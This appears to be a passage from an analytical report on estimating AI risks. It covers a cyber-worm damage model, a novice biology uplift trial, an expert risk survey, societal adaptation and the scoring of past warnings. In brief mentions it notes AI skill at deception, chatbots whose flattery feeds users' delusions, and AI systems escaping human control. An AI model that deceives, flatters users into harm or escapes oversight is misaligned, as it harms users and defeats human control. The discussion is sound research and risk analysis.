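Halstead and Righetti then lower the highest results. They consider losses above $200 billion less plausible because people would disconnect their computers as news spread, and a worm runs out of new victims as it grows. They also lower their confidence in any loss above $100 billion, because a company that has to close when a tenth of its computers fail loses little more when the rest fail. They call this adjustment a subjective guess. The Lloyd's scenarios, in which a worm locks tens of millions of computers, also put losses near $100 billion, and Halstead and Righetti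 use that figure as their worst case.

The four routes to a similar figure share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Three of them scale up the same two attacks. The minister's and the official's claims come from one news article, in which the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations rather arbitrary. Only the Lloyd's scenarios are largely separate, and Halstead and Righetti could not establish the basis for some of the scenarios' assumptions. The evidence supports "tens or hundreds of billions" fairly well, but choosing $100 billion within that range is a matter of judgement.

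#### What AI is assumed to change

Halstead and Righetti argue that by far the hardest step in making such a worm is finding a flaw in widely used software and turning it into an attack that works without any mistake by the victim. They estimate that only the most capable states would almost certainly succeed at this today, and that a moderately skilled hacker working alone would have practically no chance. They then suppose that a study finds that, with help from an AI model, a quarter of such hackers can do it with three months of full-time work. They also suppose that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards.

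The model sorts potential attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. For each class, Halstead and Righetti multiply the chance that its members are able to attack by the chance that at least one of them would be willing, which gives a yearly probability *p*. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

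Multiplying *P* by the loss from one attack gives the expected yearly damage from the first major worm. The difference between this figure with and without the AI improvement is the risk that AI adds.

The formula assumes that the five classes of attacker act independently. If they tend to attack in the same years, it overstates the chance of at least one attack, because one attacker is enough. For example, if each class had a 10 percent chance of attacking in a given year, the formula would give a 41 percent chance of at least one attack. If all five always attacked in the same years, the true chance would be 10 percent, but each of those years would bring five attacks. With safeguards, assuming independence makes a disaster look too unlikely, because all of them have to fail.

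Attacks by different classes of attacker probably cluster. WannaCry and NotPetya both used tools stolen from an American intelligence agency and leaked in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti count them as two major attacks since 2009 and get a historical rate of about 13 percent a year. Counting them as one would halve that rate. The release of a powerful AI model could act like another leak, since it would help every class at once.

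A different simplification probably makes the estimate too low. The model treats everyone in a class as equally able, so a 25 percent chance of ability applies to the whole class. If ten hackers are willing to attack and each independently has a 25 percent chance of being able to, the chance that at least one is able is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent, while the model would give at most 25 percent. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that estimating the number of attackers separately might have been better.

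#### The result and its weakest part

To supplement their own judgement, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The first round, in the summer of 2025, had 13 superforecasters and eight experts. The second, that winter, had 13 superforecasters but only four experts. Halstead and Righetti recruited whichever experts were easy to reach, and some of those experts had commented on drafts of the report.

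On these estimates, the assumed improvement in AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Within each group, the 90 percent range for expected damage spans a factor of 10 to 100. Respondents gave higher figures when asked directly about the overall risk, without going through the model. Assuming the improvement in AI raised their median estimate of total damage in 2026 two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and roughly tripled their median probability of an attack costing at least $10 billion. The direct estimates may be higher partly because they covered every worm attack in the year, while the model counts only the first. Respondents disagreed most about whether states would be willing to attack and how capable the middle classes of attacker are, which suggests that further research on these two questions would help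 most.

The size of the loss is the weakest estimate. Halstead and Righetti did not ask the respondents about it, and their own range is $1 billion to $150 billion, though elsewhere in the report they use $10 billion as the lower limit. Expected damage is proportional to the size of the loss, so the wider range alone can change it by a factor of 150.

The estimate of how many times AI would multiply the risk is more reliable because, if an attack causes the same loss with and without AI, the loss cancels out of the ratio between the two expected damages. But AI might also help attackers avoid the kind of mistake that limited WannaCry, in which case the losses would differ and no longer cancel out. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders, which becomes less realistic the longer they have access to it.

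Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had reached the assumed level when they wrote, because the strongest model they considered, Claude Mythos, was not publicly available without safeguards. They could not rule out that a version without safeguards would reach it. The median expert in their survey had expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, and both dates now look late.

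### Measuring one link

Nobody has run a study to test the worm model's central assumption, but researchers have run a similar kind of study in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, as many scenarios about engineered viruses assume. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI systems or one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together stand in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. The researchers had registered their plan in advance.

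The trial mainly measured how many people completed the whole sequence. Four of 77 people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent), so the trial found no significant difference.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its result is compatible with AI having prevented most successes or nearly tripled them. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. The trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

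The individual tasks gave more information because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

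Reading "no significant difference" as "no effect" would put a factor of 1 in the risk model and discard the possibility that AI more than doubles a novice's chances. The simulation should include the whole interval. Even so, the trial is considerably better than asking experts to guess, because it rules out the most alarming claims about the systems of mid-2025, such as a tenfold rise in the number of novices who could do all the work.

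The result doesn't carry over easily to other links or later years. The participants were not trying to hurt anyone, and a real group could include a trained biologist or keep trying for longer than one summer. AI systems have also improved a lot since August 2025, so a risk model for today needs a new trial or an explicit allowance for that improvement. These trials take months to run and analyse, so the best evidence about a link will usually be about systems that their developers have already replaced.

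### Asking experts about the whole outcome

For many AI risks, nobody has built a detailed model or measured any link, and analysts ask experts how likely a catastrophe is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), for example, reports a survey of 272 experts. For 18 of 24 areas of risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more.

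The survey used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated only the areas they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to democracy or rights on the scale of a civilisation. The experts had to assume that governments and organisations would continue as they were and "not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations".

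Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons, had the highest average, 21.5 percent. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21 percent. When the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, both averages fell to about 12 percent. Only five areas then remained above 10 percent, though none fell below 5 percent.

Losses of $100 billion are enough for a scenario to count as a catastrophe, even without the million deaths that readers are likely to picture. Halstead and Righetti estimate about that much in losses for a worst-case worm. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion during a trial run because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different harms when they rated the same risk. A forecasting tournament that required more than 800 million deaths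 produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. The difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of figures, so neither refutes the other.

The averages also hide strong disagreement. If nine experts give a catastrophe a 1 percent chance and the tenth gives it 91 percent, the average is 10 percent, a figure none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. The interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

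The experts may have been too pessimistic. People who study AI risks are more likely to answer such a survey if they are worried, and only about 20 percent of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed this one. In earlier studies of long-range forecasting, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. But the experts answered in late 2025, before the jump in cyber capabilities that made the worm survey's dates look too late, so their figures for some risks could now be too low.

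Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability across the 18 risks, and they warn readers against inferring one. If each risk had exactly a 10 percent chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. But the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If all the experts' catastrophes were the same event counted under different categories, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest figure for any single risk.

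### Decisions that rough numbers can support

An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is still useful if the decision would be the same anywhere in the range. Suppose AI adds between $1 billion and $10 billion a year to the expected damage from worms, and a government can prevent a fifth of that added damage for $100 million a year. The measure would prevent between $200 million and $2 billion in losses a year, which is more than it costs even at the low end. If it prevented only a fiftieth, it would save between $20 million and $200 million a year, and the estimate would be too rough to show whether the measure was worth its cost.

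A rough estimate is poor evidence that a risk falls just below a fixed limit. Halstead and Righetti point out that a California AI law sets a threshold of $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. A worst-case worm would clearly exceed $1 billion, but whether it would exceed $100 billion depends on the subjective adjustment that Halstead and Righetti used to bring their estimate down to that figure. A company that wanted to stay below the limit could easily make the adjustment slightly larger.

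## Why is it hard to foresee how society will adapt?

Estimates of future harm from AI are often made by projecting how a threat will grow and assuming that nothing else changes. Halstead and Righetti assume in their worm model that AI doesn't help defenders, and the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey had to assume that nobody would add protections against AI. Such assumptions are useful for showing what could happen if nobody acted, but they lead to poor predictions because people usually respond once a harm becomes visible. The harm several years from now can depend as much on when people respond as on how fast the threat grows.

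### How much the timing matters

Suppose criminals steal $10 million this year through automated phone calls, and the amount doubles every year. Five years from now, they would steal $320 million. Now suppose banks and telephone companies start fighting back in the third year, and each year's new measures cut the losses by 40 percent. Losses then grow by 20 percent a year instead of doubling, because 2 × 0.6 is 1.2.

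| Year | No response | Response from year three | Response from year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| 3 | $80 million | $48 million | $80 million |
| 4 | $160 million | $58 million | $96 million |
| 5 | $320 million | $69 million | $115 million |

By the fifth year, losses have grown about 7-fold if the banks respond earlier and 11.5-fold if they respond a year later. Shortening the fraud's doubling time from 12 months to 10.5 would do as much damage as that one-year delay. An analyst can estimate the doubling time from past losses but has no past data for estimating when the banks will act.

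The response also has to keep improving. If the banks cut losses by 40 percent with a single measure in the third year and did nothing afterwards, growth would cancel the benefit in about nine months. Even the continuing response in the table only slows the growth of the fraud. Losses would fall only if each year's measures removed more than half of them. An analyst who writes "society will adapt" in a projection therefore needs to say when, by how much and for how long, or show the results for several possible answers.

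### Where people can intervene

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to list the possible responses by following a harm through five stages. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it in a harmful way, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Society can intervene in the first two stages by changing what AI systems can do or who can get them. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the harm that follows. The paper compares adaptation with climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

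Adaptation is expected to become more important as AI gets cheaper to develop. One estimate put the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. As the number of developers grows, it becomes harder for a government to supervise them all, and more likely that one of them will release a model without safeguards.

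Adaptive measures can help people avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy the damage. Bernardi and colleagues apply these categories to election manipulation, among other cases.

| Stage | What happens | Type of measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Somebody spreads fake videos of a candidate | Avoid | Criminalise election interference; require proof that social media users are human |
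| Initial harm | Voters believe the videos | Defend | Attach a record of origin to genuine footage; label AI-generated content; warn the public |
| Wider damage | The result no longer reflects what voters want, and people lose trust in elections | Remedy | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, hold the election again |

A planner can use the table to look for gaps. The last remedy, rerunning an election, is possible, since Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all done it. But a country that has never rerun one may have no rules about how much manipulation would justify a new vote, or who would decide.

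The measures can also interfere with one another. Bernardi and colleagues describe a "liar's dividend", in which a politician dismisses genuine evidence as fake because voters believe nobody can tell the difference. A campaign that teaches people to distrust videos could therefore weaken a smear but also help a guilty candidate. The table does not show which effect would be larger, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how well any of these measures would work.

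To adapt, a society has to repeatedly assess the risks, choose measures, put them into practice and check whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can do this well. Speed also matters. If losses from phone fraud double every year and a measure starts 18 months after the problem was first assessed, the losses will by then be 2.8 times as large.

Better evidence usually arrives later in a model's development and use. Plans for a large training run can suggest what a model might be able to do. Tests before release show more, followed by records of use, and incident reports show actual harm. A government that waits for incident reports will have the least time to act on what it learns. Britain and other countries took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. By contrast, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work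 on protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had become widespread.

### Why the response resists prediction

Adaptation depends on choices that people have not yet made, including some they may make because of a warning. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives several examples of how differently such choices have turned out. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, an American senator drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid these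 restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Terrorism with dynamite, however, led to lasting growth in government surveillance. Someone who knew in 1995 exactly how good encryption would become still could not have predicted whether governments would let people use it.

Institutions also adapt at very different speeds. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with new limits, including circuit breakers that pause trading, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Air traffic control, by contrast, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this example in a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as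 Normal Technology, and observe that individual habits tend to change slowly but predictably, while institutional reform is much less certain.

Many protective measures require several institutions to act, so the slowest can determine when the protection starts. If a software company takes two months to write a security update and a hospital takes a year to install it, writing the update twice as fast protects the hospital only one month sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor think the need to involve several institutions is one reason the American government has invested so little in resilience. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of schools and hospitals have to change what they do, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily.

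Attackers adapt too. The phone fraud calculation assumed that criminals would keep using the same methods while the banks improved. If banks start to delay transfers to new accounts, criminals may ask for gift cards instead, and losses may soon return to their earlier trend.

The history of computer security shows that defenders can also gain from a tool that looks dangerous. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Later, programmers developed automated tools that find far more software flaws than people could, and made them freely available. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these tools became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they are testing. This is good evidence that a new method of attack need not give attackers a permanent advantage. It is less reassuring for organisations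 without security staff, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk during the transition to AI.

Some effects appear only when a technology is in wide use. If one job applicant in a hundred uses AI to write a cover letter, employers barely notice. If nearly all applicants do, employers can no longer use the letters to tell applicants apart, and may go back to choosing people by interview or personal recommendation. A test of how well AI writes cover letters would not reveal this change, because it depends on how millions of people respond to one another.

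Narayanan and Kapoor note that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", the name for cases in which a flattering chatbot seems to feed a user's delusions. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025, the election manipulation that many people had predicted had not materialised. The fakes may have been unpersuasive, the defences may have worked, or the warnings may have helped to prevent the harm, but we can't tell which from the absence of a disaster alone.

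In a 2021 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted both AI's technical progress and its social effects over the next five years. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, his technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction, as he later conceded. One essay is a small sample, and his critics chose the example. Still, it fits the other evidence that a good forecast of what AI can do is not enough to foresee how people will react.

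### How fast AI will spread

How quickly AI spreads through the economy determines how much time institutions have to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its capabilities improve quickly. Companies have to turn a capability into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Each step takes time, during which society can adapt.

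Organisations tend to adopt AI especially slowly for high-stakes uses. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still use statistical methods that are decades old. Organisations are cautious because newer tools can fail in practice. For example, the health software company Epic built a model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which did not help it find cases that doctors had overlooked.

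Adoption figures can exaggerate how much people use AI. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. People who argue that AI is spreading rapidly often cite ChatGPT's quick rise to 100 million users, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor it had only about 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

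The last figure also shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. Most users had not been selecting reasoning models from the menu, and use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI changed the product so that GPT-5 chose automatically when to reason at length. A hospital's need for legal approval and new procedures is a much harder barrier to remove. The survey figures also date from 2024, so they are poor evidence of how much people use the far stronger systems of late 2026.

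People who expect rapid diffusion put less weight on present habits. They argue, in Sarma and colleagues' summary, that much more capable systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that now delay their use. Competition between companies and between countries would add pressure to adopt them. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written jointly by the two camps, sets out their expectations. *AI 2027* projects that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth like that brought by earlier innovations.

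Narayanan and Kapoor argue, against the view that AI will change society rapidly, that many of the limits are outside the AI systems. A better model does not shorten the time a drug trial takes or change the law on who is liable for an accident. This argument is persuasive for medicine and transport, but less so for work done entirely on computers, where an AI system may be able to do the whole job without changes elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. METR's later judgement that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that possibility more important than it was in 2025.

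Economic data do not yet settle the disagreement. In an experiment by METR with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. A Danish study found that AI had minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) considers whether AI is a normal technology. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agrees that the economic effects have been ordinary so far, with average growth, American unemployment below 5 percent and rising employment even in some jobs that looked easy to automate.

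Sarma and colleagues point out that both camps can explain such results. New technologies often require years of training and reorganisation before productivity rises, so economists would expect even a transformative technology to have small effects at first. They doubt the question can be resolved until much more capable systems face the same barriers.

For many worst cases, however, slow adoption is less reassuring than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. A criminal can start using a new model on the day it appears, while a defender such as a hospital often has to find the money, approve the software and train its staff first. Slow diffusion delays the loss of jobs, but it can also leave defenders exposed for longer. An analyst who cites it as a reason for calm should therefore check who has to adopt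 the technology for the harm to occur, and who has to adopt it to prevent the harm.

### The adaptation buffer

Defenders do get some warning, because the most dangerous capabilities usually appear first in models that few people can use freely. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before such a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

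The buffer ends because a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach, even as the most advanced models get more expensive. Toner compares this to a world in which each year's nuclear bombs need less uranium than the last. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. She concludes that an indefinite ban on access to dangerous AI would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

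Estimates of the buffer's length depend partly on what counts as wide availability. In 2025 Toner wrote that openly available models followed the best private ones by months or years, and that tasks which once needed a world-class computing cluster could often run on a powerful laptop a couple of years later. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor counted paid access to companies' models as well as open-weight models, and put the gap between the most advanced capabilities and publicly available ones at a few months at most. An attacker who can rent computers doesn't need to wait until a model can run on a laptop. Paid access is less risky than open weights because the company can monitor it.

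These estimates are for a general gap, and the gap for a particular danger could be longer or shorter. An open-weight model might match last spring's best private model at mathematics and still be much worse at breaking into networks. An analyst making a worst-case projection needs the gap for the capability that causes the harm.

Suppose the buffer is six months, and the hospital group from the earlier example, which needs 18 months to replace its software, starts work when the dangerous capability first appears. Criminals then have the capability for a year before the hospital group is ready. If developers agree to delay open release by three months, this period falls to nine months. To avoid any exposure without such a delay, the hospital group would have to start a year before any AI system has the capability, when the only evidence is a forecast.

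Toner recommends gaining time through limited delays in releasing dangerous capabilities and better forecasts of when they will appear. Forecasting can add more time than a short delay, but starting preparation early also increases the chance of preparing for a capability that never arrives.

People may not even agree that a buffer has begun. Toner thought in 2025 that defenders already had a clear enough forecast of AI that could help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that some of its models were "on the cusp" of providing meaningful help. That summer's laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from AI. The trial doesn't contradict the forecast, which was about a capability still to come, but a health ministry deciding that autumn whether to spend money could have found support for either choice.

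The buffer can also disappear without warning. Toner notes that somebody might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and attackers would then gain the capability at the same time as everyone else. Theft can shorten the buffer too. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

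Toner does not expect adaptation to work in every case. She says she would not like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic disruption and international crises. She also excludes from this argument the danger that AI systems escape human control. A system could cause that harm from inside the company that built it, before anyone else had a copy, so there would be no warning period while the model spread.

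### Measuring the capacity to adapt

A short buffer may be enough for a well-prepared country but far too little for a less prepared one. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how prepared a country is. They assess its vulnerability (how exposed it is to a harm), coping capacity (how well it can respond and recover in the immediate aftermath), and adaptive capacity (what it does to reduce the risk over the longer term). All three are too abstract to measure directly, so the paper suggests indicators for each.

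| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Population density; basic capacity of the health system |
| Coping capacity | Available security professionals; share of organisations that install updates | Medical stockpiles; trained emergency workers |
| Adaptive capacity | Future supply of security staff; security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term emergency plans |

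Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia, using public data. They found that the country could improve in several areas, including medical stockpiles, checks on purchases of chemical and biological materials, and the supply of cybersecurity staff. They could not say whether Australia was prepared enough, because nobody has defined how much preparation is enough. Many of their sources only ranked countries, and the best-prepared country may still be unprepared. Some data were out of date, and they found no cybersecurity index that published useful detail behind its scores.

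The indicators were not combined into an overall score, which was probably wise. Combining them would require weights, and there is little evidence about how many trained emergency workers make up for a missing stockpile. A high average could also hide one weakness that causes most of the damage. A country with excellent security standards but no spare electrical transformers might prevent many small attacks and still be unable to recover from a large one.

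The Global Health Security Index, which Gandhi and colleagues found useful for biological risks, shows how hard it is to check such indicators. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness, but COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans. The example shows that a government can have laboratories, experts and plans and still respond badly, though one country can't show that the whole index is worthless. Indicators of resources leave out the political choices that make adaptation hard to predict.

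Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use the results to decide where stronger safeguards are needed. This could work for accidents and for harms that stay within one country. It is less useful against cyberattacks, because a criminal in a well-prepared country can attack a hospital in a poorly prepared one. It would also help little with open-weight models, which people can download anywhere.

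The framework also describes a country at a single moment, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge. To compare a country's capacity with a buffer of a few months, a planner would want to know how long the country takes to act. Records of how many days hospitals took to install their last urgent security update would be a good start. Unlike a count of security professionals, they would show how much of the buffer hospitals are likely to use before they are safe.

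## What does the record of earlier warnings show?

Examples chosen to support one side don't show how often warnings are right. People who doubt warnings about AI can cite earlier alarms that came to nothing, and people who share the worry can cite dangers that officials ignored. Measuring how often warnings are right would require scoring them fairly, which is difficult because a warning can change the outcome it describes.

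### Why warnings are hard to score

If an engineer predicts that a bridge will collapse within five years and the city repairs it in time, the prediction would look like a false alarm in a simple count. The consultant John Vanston argues in *Better forecasts* that the best forecasts often never come true, because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) treats accuracy as desirable but not essential, since nobody can know at the time of a decision whether a forecast is accurate.

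A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chip makers, investors and governments began to plan by this rule, known as Moore's law. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. The law therefore held for so long partly because companies coordinated their plans around it. Warnings about AI could have a similar effect, since a forecast that very powerful AI is close can attract money and researchers, who may bring it closer.

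For a warning about a danger, there are four possible situations.

| | People act | People don't act |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Little harm, if the action works; the warning looks like a false alarm | Harm; the warning looks right |
| The danger isn't real | No harm; the action gets undeserved credit | No harm; the warning looks like a false alarm |

Serious harm follows a warning only when the danger is real and nobody prevents it, so the absence of harm is weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, 40 of which describe real dangers, and people act on 30 of those 40 and prevent the harm. Harm then follows ten warnings, and someone who counts only disasters would conclude that 10 percent of the warnings were right instead of 40 percent. When a warning concerns a rare disaster, a decade without one is also likely even if the danger is real and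 nobody acts.

The best way to tell the cells apart is usually to compare places that acted with similar places that did not. Suppose one bank starts to delay large transfers, and its fraud losses fall from $10 million to $6 million. At a similar bank without delays, losses fall from $10 million to $9 million. The delay probably accounts for about $3 million of the first bank's improvement. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit if the thieves moved to the second bank, and understates it if the first bank's reports helped the police catch thieves who robbed both. Investigators can also check the steps in between, such as what happened to the transfers that the bank delayed.

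### Five warnings and their outcomes

#### The year-2000 computer problem

Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Programmers warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read the year as 1900, and some people predicted power cuts and bank failures. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong.

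Programmers could show that the fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching a program fail. Some errors got through. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It is much less clear that the repairs prevented a catastrophe. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less than the United States and also had few serious failures. This comparison probably understates the value of the repairs, because those countries relied less on computers and used software that American companies had already corrected. Still, it suggests that some organisations could have waited for minor systems to fail and fixed them afterwards. The evidence suggests that people mostly prevented a real danger, but that the worst case was exaggerated.

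#### Ozone depletion

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. They were right about the cause, but nobody had predicted the large seasonal hole in the ozone layer that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later phased out nearly all production of these gases. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

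Nobody can observe an Earth that kept using CFCs, so the evidence that the treaty banning them worked comes from the steps between emissions and ozone loss. Research flights over Antarctica in 1987 found that ozone was low exactly where reactive chlorine was high. After 2012, emissions of one banned CFC unexpectedly rose, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The decline of that gas in the atmosphere slowed, then sped up again once the emissions fell. In a NASA simulation of a world without the treaty, about two thirds of the ozone layer disappears by 2065. That figure depends on the assumption that CFC production would have kept growing by 3 percent a year, but the chemistry leaves little doubt that the danger was real and that the treaty reduced it.

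#### Ehrlich's famines

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade. World population has more than doubled since 1968.

Ehrlich's warning can't be credited with preventing the harm he predicted. He wrote that the deaths would occur whatever emergency programmes people started, and the response was under way before his book appeared. Plant breeders had spent two decades developing more productive wheat, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich projected population growth forward but gave too little weight to how farmers would adapt. Fear of overpopulation also caused harm by helping to justify a campaign in the mid-1970s in which Indian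 officials pressed millions of people into sterilisation.

#### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version. It said people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The delay can't explain why little harm followed, because anyone could download the full model from November onwards and other researchers had built similar models before then. GPT-2 itself was therefore probably not very dangerous, and the warning looks wrong if it was about that model. Spammers and propagandists did adopt much better models a few years later, so as a warning about the technology it looks early. "Early" is a fairer description here than it would be for a firm prediction, because OpenAI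 had described the staged release partly as an experiment in how to publish such work.

#### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information, including material made with AI, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Dozens of countries held elections that year. Attempts to deceive voters included phone calls that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. But nobody has shown that AI fakes decided a national election.

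Defences varied widely. South Korea banned deepfakes from campaigns for 90 days before its parliamentary election, while the United States had no federal ban. The two countries are hard to compare because they differ in so many other ways, so the content of the fakes is more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 cases of AI use in elections and found that about half were not meant to deceive anyone. In most of the others, the same deception would have been cheap without AI. This suggests that forecasters overestimated how much the cost of making fakes had limited deception. It is weaker evidence about future elections, in which the fakes will be more convincing.

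These five cases can't show how often warnings turn out to be false alarms. People still discuss them because they are striking, and another author could have chosen asbestos, leaded petrol and smoking, where the warnings were right and governments acted late. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of every warning made in some past year, including forgotten ones, compiled before they looked at the outcomes, and nobody keeps such a list.

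### Studies that score many forecasts

Researchers have come closer to a fair sample when studying technology forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn, who had brought scenarios into nuclear planning, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists assess the list. The panel considered fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communication.

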